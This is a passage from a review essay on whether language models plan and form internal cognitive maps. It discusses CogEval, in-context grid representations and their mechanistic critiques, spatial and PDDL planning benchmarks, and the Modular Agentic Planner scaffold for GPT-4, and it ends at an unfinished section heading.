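Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded on the simpler graphs by reusing routes from the prompt. The six-room prompt describes each walk from beginning to end, so a model can find the answer by looking up which walk ended with more money. After a change, it has to alter only one step of a route the prompt already gives. The community prompts list single connections, so the model has to construct the routes itself. If so, the easy tasks did not test planning, which would explain why a long corridor was easier than a small tree.

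The team then tried telling GPT-4 how to search. One instruction described breadth-first search, which visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. It always finds a shortest path when all steps count equally. The other described depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up. Both instructions helped GPT-4 count clusters at the two lower temperatures and find paths within a cluster. For paths to the next cluster, only breadth-first search at a temperature of 0.5 helped, and only slightly. In the supplement, Momennejad and colleagues call the effects neither consistent nor monotonic.

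In another experiment in the supplement, the researchers asked GPT-4 to divide 15 states into groups. The states formed three blocks of five, and the researchers added connections within the blocks until all the states in a block were linked to one another. They compared GPT-4's grouping with a standard algorithm's. GPT-4 did badly when connections were sparse and better as they became dense, and the researchers take its uneven performance as a sign that it lacked a working understanding of structure. GPT-4 may have done better on dense blocks because the same names appear together more often in the list of connections, so a model could group them without representing the graph as a whole.

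### From failure to a missing map

We would expect invented doors and circular routes from a planner without a map, but also from one that had the connections available and no orderly way to search them. A breadth-first search has to keep track of which states it has visited and which it still has to visit. A person would probably do this on paper. GPT-4 could have used its written output in the same way, but it had no training in long searches of this kind, and a general description of an algorithm is a poor substitute for that training.

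The experiment with search instructions is relevant to this explanation but does not settle it. If lack of working space were the only problem, the instruction to search step by step should perhaps have helped more than it did. But the instruction contained no worked example and did not make the model write down each stage. Momennejad and colleagues had a reason not to go further: a sufficiently regimented prompt makes the model execute someone else's algorithm, so success would be little evidence of its own ability to plan. A model that wrote out a long search unprompted would avoid this difficulty, but no model in the study had been trained by reinforcement learning to do so.

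The comparison with people is also less direct because the human results come only from people who had shown they knew the layout. In the 2017 castle experiment, the researchers excluded 27 of 115 recruits who hadn't learned the best moves. There was no equivalent check for the language models. They didn't have to memorize anything, but a bare list of connections may be a worse starting point for planning than a walk through the building.

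No human took the text version. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge this in the NeurIPS paper and leave the comparison with humans to future studies. Nobody knows how many people would find a shortest path across a 15-state community graph from a written list of connections, or how they would answer the ambiguous shortcut question. I expect people would do well on the shortest-path task with pencil and paper but struggle without them.

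A system that fails a revaluation test may still have machinery for planning. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier work in which MuZero, Dreamer v2 and PlaNet failed to adapt flexibly to changed rewards, although all three are reinforcement-learning systems that learn an internal model of their environment and use it to choose actions. Similarly, some people could draw the sunburst maze but did not take the shortcut. The September preprint included a prompt that asked the language models to draw a map of the environment. The drawings might have helped to distinguish having a map from using one, but the preprint's table of scores has no entry for them.

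CogEval therefore gives good evidence that the models of 2023 planned badly when they had to build a route from separate connections, but much weaker evidence about why. The contrast between listing and chaining counts against the simplest version of the missing-map hypothesis, which is that the models never took in the connections. It does not settle whether they lacked a map or lacked control.

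Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues became more cautious in their wording as they revised the paper. They subtitled an early version of *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval* "No Emergent Planning". They dropped the subtitle from the main title of the September preprint, but still concluded there that language models "do not have emergent planning capacities". In the summary of the NeurIPS version, they reported only poor performance across eight models. In the discussion of that version, they also excluded simpler graphs from the negative finding and omitted a passage from the preprint suggesting that scale might have been a costly shortcut to skills that smaller, better-designed models could acquire.

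### Later models

A search found no reruns of CogEval on reasoning models. Mondal and colleagues later used some of the same graphs, but they were testing their modular design, not giving the original tasks to a newer model on its own. The published CogEval scores are for models from 2023, so they cannot show whether the failures persisted in later models.

*SpatialBench* covers a fairly similar subject. It tests GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat on finding the shortest path through a maze, presented either as a list of connected squares or as a grid of characters. Comparing the two formats could help show how much performance depends on how a prompt describes the structure. But the mazes are square grids instead of community graphs, and none of the three tasks requires a new plan after a reward or connection changes.

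The prompts are public, so the experiments would be easy to rerun. But reusing the prompts unchanged would be a mistake, because the team also released the models' conversations, and a newer model may have trained on both the questions and the answers. A fair test would need new graphs and names, a shortcut question with only one correct answer, and a human comparison group given the same text. It should also score the list of connections and the route separately for each problem, so that a wrong route from a correct list counts as a failure to chain the connections rather than to read them.

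## Whether language models form internal maps

CogEval scored only the models' answers, so it could not distinguish a model without a map from one that had a map but failed to use it. Since 2025, several groups have looked for maps in language models' internal activity. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "having a map" can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, a language model has an internal map if researchers can read the structure of a problem from the model's internal activity. In the six-room problem, they could tell from the activity alone that room 3 opens onto room 5. In a stronger sense, the model must also use this activity to produce its answer, which researchers can check by altering the activity and seeing whether the answer changes. In the strongest sense, the model must also be able to use the same representation for a new task, such as finding a detour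 through rooms it has so far only had to list.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but the model does not use it for the task at hand. They call it deployable if it causally affects the response, and flexibly deployable if it also does so outside the context that produced it. Only a flexibly deployable representation is a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, because such a map is for finding new routes.

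The evidence from animals can be sorted in the same way. Place-cell recordings show that researchers can read a rat's location from its neurons. The effects of hippocampal damage suggest that rats use this activity, and the detour experiment suggests that they can apply what they know to a new problem. The people who could draw the sunburst maze but did not take the shortcut had a map that they did not use for that task.

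### A grid hidden in a walk

The clearest case of a readable map comes from *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025). (They are not the Park and colleagues who scanned people judging competence and popularity.) They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a neighbour above, below, left or right, listing each word it visits. The prompt contains only this list, so the model isn't told about the grid. The model has to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counts as correct.

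The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Park and colleagues averaged its internal activity for each word over the most recent stretch of the walk, then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The points had no clear order after a short walk, but after a long one they formed a grid in the later layers, with each word beside its neighbours. When the researchers arranged the words in a ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours, the points formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their assigned positions in the ring.

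A plot can mislead, so the researchers also measured how well the activity matched the hidden structure. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, is

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activity. It would also be low if all the words had nearly the same activity, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the same sum taken over all pairs of words. They add a second measure, distance correlation, which compares how far apart two words are in the model's activity with how many steps apart they are in the structure.

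Suppose that four words stand in a row, apple–car–bird–water, and that the activity for each word is a single number:

| | apple | car | bird | water | Energy, as a share of all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity follows the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Activity is scrambled | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.2 |

In the first case, the squared gaps between neighbours are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. In the second, they are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. The squared gaps between all six pairs add up to 20 in both cases.

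In Llama, the energy fell as the walk grew longer, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also report that people who see walks through a network of pictures develop a similar structure in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex.

An experiment with the days of the week arranged on a ring in shuffled order shows why a plot alone can't establish what a model uses. The two strongest directions in the model's activity still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

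### Whether the model uses the grid

If the model uses the grid, then moving a word on it should change the prediction. Park and colleagues tested this by editing the activity for the last word so that its coordinates in the plot matched those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new location 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when they left the activity alone. On the ring, the figures were 61 and 20 per cent. Park and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and the causal link as incomplete.

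*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that a model can solve the task by copying, without a grid. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so any word copied this way is a valid answer. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and two kinds of head are known to form circuits that do this copying. Previous-token heads pass each word's information to the word after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word last time.

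Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. With all of them on, it assigned about 90 per cent of its probability to valid neighbours after about a thousand words. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40 per cent, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30 per cent. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85 per cent. The grid was still present without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

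Arditi's explanation is that the previous-token heads create the grid as a by-product. They mix into each word's activity some of the activity of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, a word's activity then contains a little of each of its neighbours. To test whether this is enough, Arditi gave 16 words random activity eᵢ and applied a single round of mixing,

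ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i.

The plot of the mixed activity showed a clear grid. This toy model doesn't predict or plan anything, so a grid in a plot is poor evidence that a network has inferred the layout. Arditi acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads operate from the start.

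A replication by Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, suggests that the grid is more than a by-product. Ransome deleted the three directions in Llama's activity that carried most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7. Removing only the 32 main copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and deleting the grid as well lowered it to 20, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. But on Arditi's account, the grid directions carry information about which words are neighbours, which a copying circuit might need too. The deletion therefore shows that the model uses something in those directions, but not necessarily the overall layout.

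In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama text that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When each structure supplied about half of the text, both appeared in Llama's activity, along separate sets of directions. They argue that pure copying would have produced one blurred mixture.

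They then prepared pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. While the model processed the ring prompt, they replaced its activity at the last word with the activity from the grid prompt. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model's preferences became those of the grid prompt, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. The layer 30 result is less impressive than it looks, because Llama has only 32 layers and computes its prediction from the activity at that position, so replacing the activity that late comes close to replacing the answer.

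In a gentler and more informative intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activity on grid walks and on ring walks, then added this one difference to its activity on new ring walks. At the highest strength they tried, this moved the model's preferences 45 per cent of the way to the grid, compared with 2 per cent for a random change of the same size. The model therefore has some general signal for which structure a walk is on, and this signal affects its predictions.

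The researchers also report that replacing late-layer activity favoured grid connections that had never occurred in the ring prompt. They take this as evidence against simple replay, but the replacement activity came from a long grid walk in which those connections had probably occurred, so the model might have copied them from that walk. Normalized energy on the ring also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the walk grew longer, which counts against their case because a lower value would mean a better match.

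Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that language models infer structure and copy local transitions in parallel. That seems the most reasonable reading of these experiments, although the evidence for copying is stronger.

### Giving the model a different task

Models form the grid while continuing a walk. Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model could use the grid for anything else. They studied three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They first confirmed that the models' activity came to reflect the hidden structure.

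The task hardly changes between the two conditions of their first experiment. In the prefilled condition, the walk appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the instruction condition, the walk appears in the user's message, and the model has to give the next word in its reply. The only real difference is a few formatting tokens between the last word of the walk and the prediction. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, and longer walks did not help. The models' activity matched the structure equally well in both conditions, or slightly better in the instruction condition.

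Arditi's copying circuit would explain this. It looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, but in the instruction condition the current token is a formatting mark instead of a word from the walk. A model that used a map of the grid should have been able to answer after the interruption.

The second experiment, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, is closer to using a map. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that links words by their positions on the grid. One rule, for instance, pairs each word with the word two rows below it. The model then has to apply the rule to a word not in the examples. The words are unrelated in meaning, so the model needs the layout to find the rule.

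The open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, a model could score 33 per cent by naming a random neighbour from the walk. That doesn't work for the two-step rule, but elimination might. The six examples in that prompt use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses one more, so choosing at random among the remaining three would also give 33 per cent. A score of 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the models used the layout.

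To check whether the models had failed because they could not learn a rule from examples, Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates of every word in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75 per cent for some models on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The researchers also found that the models' activity for the words matched the grid less well in the examples, where the models needed that structure, than it had earlier, during the walk.

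The models might also have failed to connect the examples to the walk. To test this, Lepori and colleagues gave them several complete rounds of the task, each with its own walk and examples, before the final question, but the models still did poorly. The researchers conclude that the representations are largely inert, and the two experiments together support this well for models of this size.

Stating the coordinates makes an inert map usable, but it also tells the model which way is down. Without them, a model that knows all the connections still has to work out the direction from the examples, because a random walk looks the same when the grid is rotated or reflected. Some of the failures may come from this extra step.

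### Reasoning models on the hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues gave the same rule-finding task to four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each walk was 1,500 words long, except for the lines, which used 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

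These models did better than the open ones, but mostly on lines, where some had real success with the one-step and two-step rules. On grids their accuracy collapsed. Learning the rule was again not the problem, because both Gemini models reached the highest accuracy the test could measure when the coordinates were stated. Continuing a walk was not the problem either, since all the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at naming a valid next word, especially on grids.

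The researchers could not inspect the internal activity of these models, so they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. They accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places. Both models did fairly well by this lenient standard, but not perfectly. Recognizing a 4-by-4 grid is much easier than knowing where each word belongs, which the rule requires. When the prompt gave the grid's size and explained that the examples mapped one position to another, the models improved but still made mistakes.

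Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning made it worse at both tasks. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better, particularly at continuing walks on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written steps, Flash had to rely on internal representations that were more accurate than its written attempts. If so, written steps can interfere with the use of an internal map as well as substitute for one.

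All four models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones exist. The results show that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably turn a long random walk into a usable grid, but leave open whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can produce this ability.

### The same maze in two formats

A solver with an internal map should also perform about equally well when the same problem is presented in a different format. A person can learn how the six rooms connect from a floor plan or from a list of doors, and once they have represented those connections, finding a route no longer depends on the format. A large difference in performance between formats therefore suggests that the solver is relying on features of the text.

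Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, the study behind *SpatialBench*, tested this with 50 mazes of each size, given either as a list of connected squares or as a drawing made of characters. With instructions to reason step by step, the models found the expected path in these percentages of mazes:

| | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawing | 7×7, list | 7×7, drawing | 9×9, list | 9×9, drawing |
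|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Without instructions to reason, Gemini solved only 8 per cent of the smallest mazes when given the list, but the same 34 per cent when given the drawing. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on format-specific methods and do not build robust spatial models.

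This conclusion calls for caution because a solver first has to extract the connections from the text. This is harder with a drawing, where a model that reads text in sequence has to count columns to work out which squares touch. Someone who misreads a floor plan may still be good at building mental maps. Asking the models to convert each drawing into a list of connections before solving it would separate reading errors from planning errors.

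The scores for the drawings are also suspiciously similar. On the smallest mazes, four different models scored between 26 and 34 per cent, and Gemini's score was the same with and without reasoning. Something in the prompts or the scoring may have capped the results. Li and colleagues counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched the stored solution, although the mazes contained loops and allowed several routes. That rule alone cannot explain the gap between the drawings and the lists, because it applied to both, but the way the drawings encode the mazes is worth checking.

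In another task, the models answered four questions about distances in one maze, and the last question repeated the first. Gemini usually recomputed the answer from scratch, whereas Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues treat recomputation as a sign that a model is not accumulating spatial knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a person with a good map may also retrace a route to be sure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode structure without using it consistently.

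### Wandering and shortest paths

The studies discussed so far examined finished models, so it is hard to tell what in their training would lead to a map. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, instead trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with 124 million weights, on different kinds of journey through 4-by-4 grids. The squares in every grid had new two-letter names, so a model had to work out the layout from the prompt rather than memorize it. Each journey listed the direction of every step and the square it led to.

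The first model learned to predict each next step in random walks of 120 steps. The second learned to produce a shortest path from one given square to another after reading a walk that visited each of the 16 squares once. A third began as a copy of the second and received further training on shortest paths, this time after random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

The researchers could read a square's position from the wandering model's internal activity using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict coordinates from activity. By layer 8 of 12, the probe accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. In the shortest-path model, squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had nearly the same representation.

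To find out whether the models used these representations, the researchers erased the activity for all earlier direction words in one layer at a time. They gave the wandering model loops such as north, west, south, east, and asked for the square where the loop ended. For loops of four or more steps, it nearly always failed when they erased the directions in the early layers, but was always right when they erased them at layer 8 or later. By then it had evidently combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them. The accuracy of the shortest-path models rose gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, which suggests that they kept working from the list of directions. The third model did the same, although its extra training had made it more adaptable.

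The wandering model's map also carried over to larger grids. On 5-by-5 grids, it made a correct next step 98.3 per cent of the time. The second model was perfect on its original task but solved only 3.6 per cent of the paths from one edge of a 5-by-5 grid to the other. These paths require four steps in the same direction, which no path on a 4-by-4 grid does. The third model solved 78 per cent of them. The comparison between wandering and shortest paths is uneven because making one valid step is easier than producing a whole shortest path.

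These results resemble latent learning, in which rats learned a maze by wandering through it without food. The wandering model also had no destination, and it formed a map just by learning to predict where each step would lead. The models trained to reach a goal learned a method for reaching it and little else, perhaps because their training rewarded them only for the path and not for predicting the walk before it, so representing the whole layout was less useful.

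The analogy with the rats is incomplete. The rats later used their knowledge to get to food, but Baumgartner and colleagues did not ask the wandering model to find a route to a goal, so whether it could plan is unknown. The model passes the tests of a readable map and a used one, and part of the test of flexible use, since it could close loops and handle larger grids. The experiment counts strongly against the idea that transformers trained to predict text cannot form maps. It also suggests that training only on solutions to planning problems could be a poor way to produce maps.

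### Judging one action and judging what is reachable

In most planning problems, actions have conditions and effects, which makes these problems very different from grids and walks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal notation for planning problems. Some questions are about a single action, such as what it changes. Others are about everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which fact must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the six rooms, whether a door leads from room 1 to room 3 is a question of the first kind, and whether a visitor who enters room 1 can ever reach room 6 is a question of the second.

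Huang and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion weights. They used a statistical method from educational testing that infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, and the chance that model i answers question j correctly was

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

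θ stands for ability, b for difficulty, and σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. The numbers for the two abilities are multiplied, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18.

The first ability mostly concerns judging actions and their immediate effects, and the second mostly concerns what is reachable. Larger models were much better at the first. Each unit increase in the logarithm of model size was associated with a gain of 4.34 in the first ability and 0.07 in the second. Reasoning before answering was associated with a gain of 1.81 in the first and a loss of 0.39 in the second. Letting a model keep notes in files as it searched did not help with reachability either.

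Not every result fits this division. Listing every action possible at a given moment is a question about the present, but the largest Qwen3.5 model, with reasoning, answered only 39.2 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 56.9 per cent of questions about whether facts are reachable. The models may have trouble producing complete lists, whether or not the items lie in the future. This would explain why they did far better on questions about unreachable actions when they only had to say yes or no to a suggested answer.

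Huang and colleagues also compared the Qwen3.5 models' answers with what a linear probe could read from their activity. When judging whether a suggested answer was valid, the models were right 50 per cent of the time on average, and the probe 66 per cent. In 32 per cent of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, much as one would expect if the information was present but unused. The gap was widest for the immediate effects of an action, where the probe reached 88 per cent. For two of the three kinds of question about reachability and necessary facts, the probe reached only about 58 per cent. The models seem to lack much of the information needed for those questions, so better ways of extracting it would probably not be enough.

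The researchers fitted the probe to examples labelled as valid or invalid, an advantage the models did not have. Some of the 16 points may reflect what the probe learned from those labels. The figures also imply that the model was right and the probe wrong in about 16 per cent of cases, so the probe is an imperfect measure of what a model can use.

In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete and correct list of the facts reachable in each problem. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9 to 70.0 per cent. A misleading list lowered its accuracy, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4 per cent, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. The model could thus use a map that it could not build, the reverse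 of the inert grids in Gemma and OLMo. However, a correct list did not help it identify the facts that every plan must pass through (53.8 per cent without the list and 52.3 with it). The study included no proprietary models, so it does not show whether the most capable systems share the weakness.

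## The Modular Agentic Planner

Huang and colleagues helped a model by giving it facts it could not work out for itself. In *A Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Mondal and colleagues (2023) instead helped GPT-4 coordinate the parts of planning, which they judged it could perform separately but not together. If they were right, an outside program that coordinates these parts should make the same model plan better without changing its weights.

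Engineers call such outside code a scaffold. The team first named theirs LLM-PFC, after the prefrontal cortex, and later MAP, the Modular Agentic Planner. A revised preprint is titled *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.

### Six modules and a loop

Each module is a separate call to GPT-4 with its own instructions and, in most experiments, two or three worked examples. Webb and colleagues liken each one to a brain region:

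| Module | Task | Region |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Monitor | Checks moves against the rules and explains any error | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the state that a move leads to | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
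| Orchestrator | Judges whether the subgoal or goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

Some neuroscientists think the orbitofrontal cortex holds a cognitive map of the task, which is why the Predictor is matched to that region. But the Predictor doesn't have to learn a map, because the rules are in its prompt. MAP also has no counterpart to the hippocampus. It is therefore designed as if GPT-4's trouble with planning came more from a lack of control than from the lack of a map.

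Ordinary code runs the modules in nested loops:

1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal.
2. The Actor proposes two moves. If the Monitor rejects one, the Actor receives the reason and tries again, for at most ten rounds.
3. The Predictor works out where each move leads. The code repeats the second step from each new state, so the search looks two moves ahead along up to four branches.
4. The Evaluator estimates the distance from the end of each branch to the subgoal. The code adds the first move of the best branch to the plan and starts again from the state it leads to.
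5. When the Orchestrator judges that the lists or rooms match the subgoal, the code switches to the final goal.

Despite its name, the Orchestrator only compares a state with a goal. The code does the orchestrating.

### One problem, move by move

The team tested MAP on a disguised Tower of Hanoi, with numbers in three lists instead of disks on pegs, so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the familiar puzzle. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to an empty list or one whose numbers are all smaller. Suppose list A holds 0, 1 and 2, lists B and C are empty, and the goal is to move all three numbers to C in ascending order.

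The number 0 has to reach C first, so 1 and 2 must be out of the way. The TaskDecomposer sets the subgoal of leaving 0 in A with 1 and 2 in B. The Actor might then propose moving 1 from A to B, or 2 from A to C. The first move would put 1 where the subgoal requires it, but 1 is not the last number in A, so the Monitor rejects the move and states which rule it breaks. The Actor proposes moving 2 to B instead, and the Monitor accepts.

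The Predictor now works out both options. If 2 goes to C, then 1 can go to B, which leaves the lists one move short of the subgoal. If 2 goes to B, every possible second move leaves them at least two moves away. If the Evaluator estimates these distances correctly, the code selects the move 2 to C. In the next two rounds 1 and then 2 go to B, and the Orchestrator confirms the subgoal. Four more moves (0 to C, 2 to A, 1 to C, 2 to C) solve the puzzle in a total of seven, the fewest possible.

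### Results with GPT-4

The first version of the preprint compared MAP only with GPT-4 on its own, with and without worked examples. The revised version added stronger competitors, including Tree of Thoughts, an earlier scaffold that has a model propose and evaluate several lines of reasoning. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples | GPT-4 with examples and chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | MAP |
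|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 42 | 6 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 24 |
| Four-step path | 20 | 42 | 47 | 50 | 95 |
| Detour | 54 | 38 | 69 | 33 | 85 |
| Reward revaluation | 31 | 54 | 54 | 36 | 48 |

The last three tasks use one of CogEval's community graphs. In her talk on the published version, Momennejad gives the same figures, a rise from 11 to 74 per cent on the Tower of Hanoi and from 50 to 95 per cent on four-step paths. The first comparison favours MAP, because its modules had worked examples and the GPT-4 baseline did not. Against GPT-4 with examples, the rise is from 46 to 74 per cent. The 50 per cent for Tree of Thoughts is an average, and its best plans reached 63 per cent, still well below MAP.

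MAP scored slightly lower than GPT-4 given examples on reward revaluation, one of the standard tests of whether a subject plans. The task had only 13 problems, so the difference means little, but MAP did not show the large gains it made on other tasks. On detours, where one door closes and another opens, MAP did better than every competitor's average.

The team also used two sets of problems from PlanBench, a benchmark from researchers in automated planning. In Logistics, which involves delivering packages, GPT-4 solved 7 per cent and MAP 24 per cent. In Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking task with misleading names for the actions, GPT-4 solved 0.2 per cent and MAP 27.4 per cent. With worked examples alone, GPT-4 solved 7.8 per cent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, and MAP without examples solved 8.2 per cent. The modules and the examples were about equally useful on their own, but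 combining them helped much more.

The design also helped a smaller model. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights solved 29 per cent of the three-disk puzzles with chain of thought and 50 per cent as part of MAP, slightly more than GPT-4 solved when given examples.

### Removing modules

To find out which parts mattered, Webb and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the three-disk puzzles:

| Version | Solved (%) | Invalid moves (%) |
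|---|---|---|
| Complete MAP | 74 | 0 |
| Without TaskDecomposer | 50 | 0 |
| Without tree search | 32 | 0 |
| Without Monitor | 27 | 31 |

Removing the Monitor did the most damage, partly because a plan counted as a solution only if it contained no invalid move. Yet GPT-4 with examples made only 12 per cent invalid moves without any Monitor. MAP may create some of the errors that its Monitor catches, since the Actor has to offer two different moves even when it has only one good idea. (In her talk, Momennejad says that other methods made up to 31 per cent invalid moves. In the preprint, 31 per cent is the figure for MAP without its Monitor, and GPT-4 alone reached 50 per cent on four disks.)

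Checking the rules is not enough. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. The program blocked every illegal move, so it was in effect a perfect Monitor. Both models, run without their reasoning modes, failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, but the result agrees with MAP's poor score without tree search.

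The TaskDecomposer raises a different problem, because its prompt explains a strategy for this particular puzzle. The strategy, called goal recursion, is to clear away whatever blocks a number before placing it, and to apply the same rule to the blockers. When Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 this strategy along with examples and chain of thought, it solved 50 per cent of the puzzles, the same as MAP without its TaskDecomposer. The complete MAP still did much better, but some of its success on this puzzle depends on human advice about how to solve it.

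### The cost

MAP needed about 149 calls to GPT-4 for each three-disk puzzle, using roughly 109,000 input tokens and 14,500 output tokens. GPT-4 with examples needed one call, with 811 input tokens and 190 output tokens. A more efficient version of MAP reused stored answers to repeated questions, which cut the number of calls to 42 without lowering accuracy.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because Tree of Thoughts made 46 calls per puzzle and solved only 6 per cent. Looking further ahead had limited value. The efficient version solved 55 per cent of puzzles when it looked one move ahead, 72 per cent with two moves and 69 per cent with three, although three moves required about 50 per cent more calls than two.

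### Coordination and components

These results support the diagnosis of poor coordination in GPT-4. The same weights produced much better plans when outside code chose which question the model answered next. On four-step paths, MAP ran without the TaskDecomposer, a separate Predictor or tree search, so most of the improvement there probably came from the Monitor checking the Actor's proposals. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 invented doors in its plans but could recognize them as invalid when asked.

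The claim that all the components were already present is less well supported. Webb and colleagues examined one run in which MAP failed 6 of 24 puzzles. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. In all six failures, however, the Actor missed the useful moves at least once, and the Evaluator failed at least once to favour a good move. Two failures also involved a bad subgoal. The Evaluator used a formula that GPT-4 itself had suggested, which adds up how far each number is from its place. The formula doesn't account for what is in the way, so some errors were to be expected. GPT-4 could apply rules and predict the effect of a move almost perfectly, but it was worse at judging which moves were good, and coordinating the modules could not fully make up for that.

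The experiments don't show that the modules have to be separate, since a single model might do the same work in one chain of thought. The worked examples given to GPT-4 for chain of thought explained the reason for each correct move, but didn't show how to reject a bad move or compare two branches. A fairer test would teach one model to do both in a continuous text and give it as many tokens as MAP. Reasoning models come close to meeting these conditions.

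### The role of the brain

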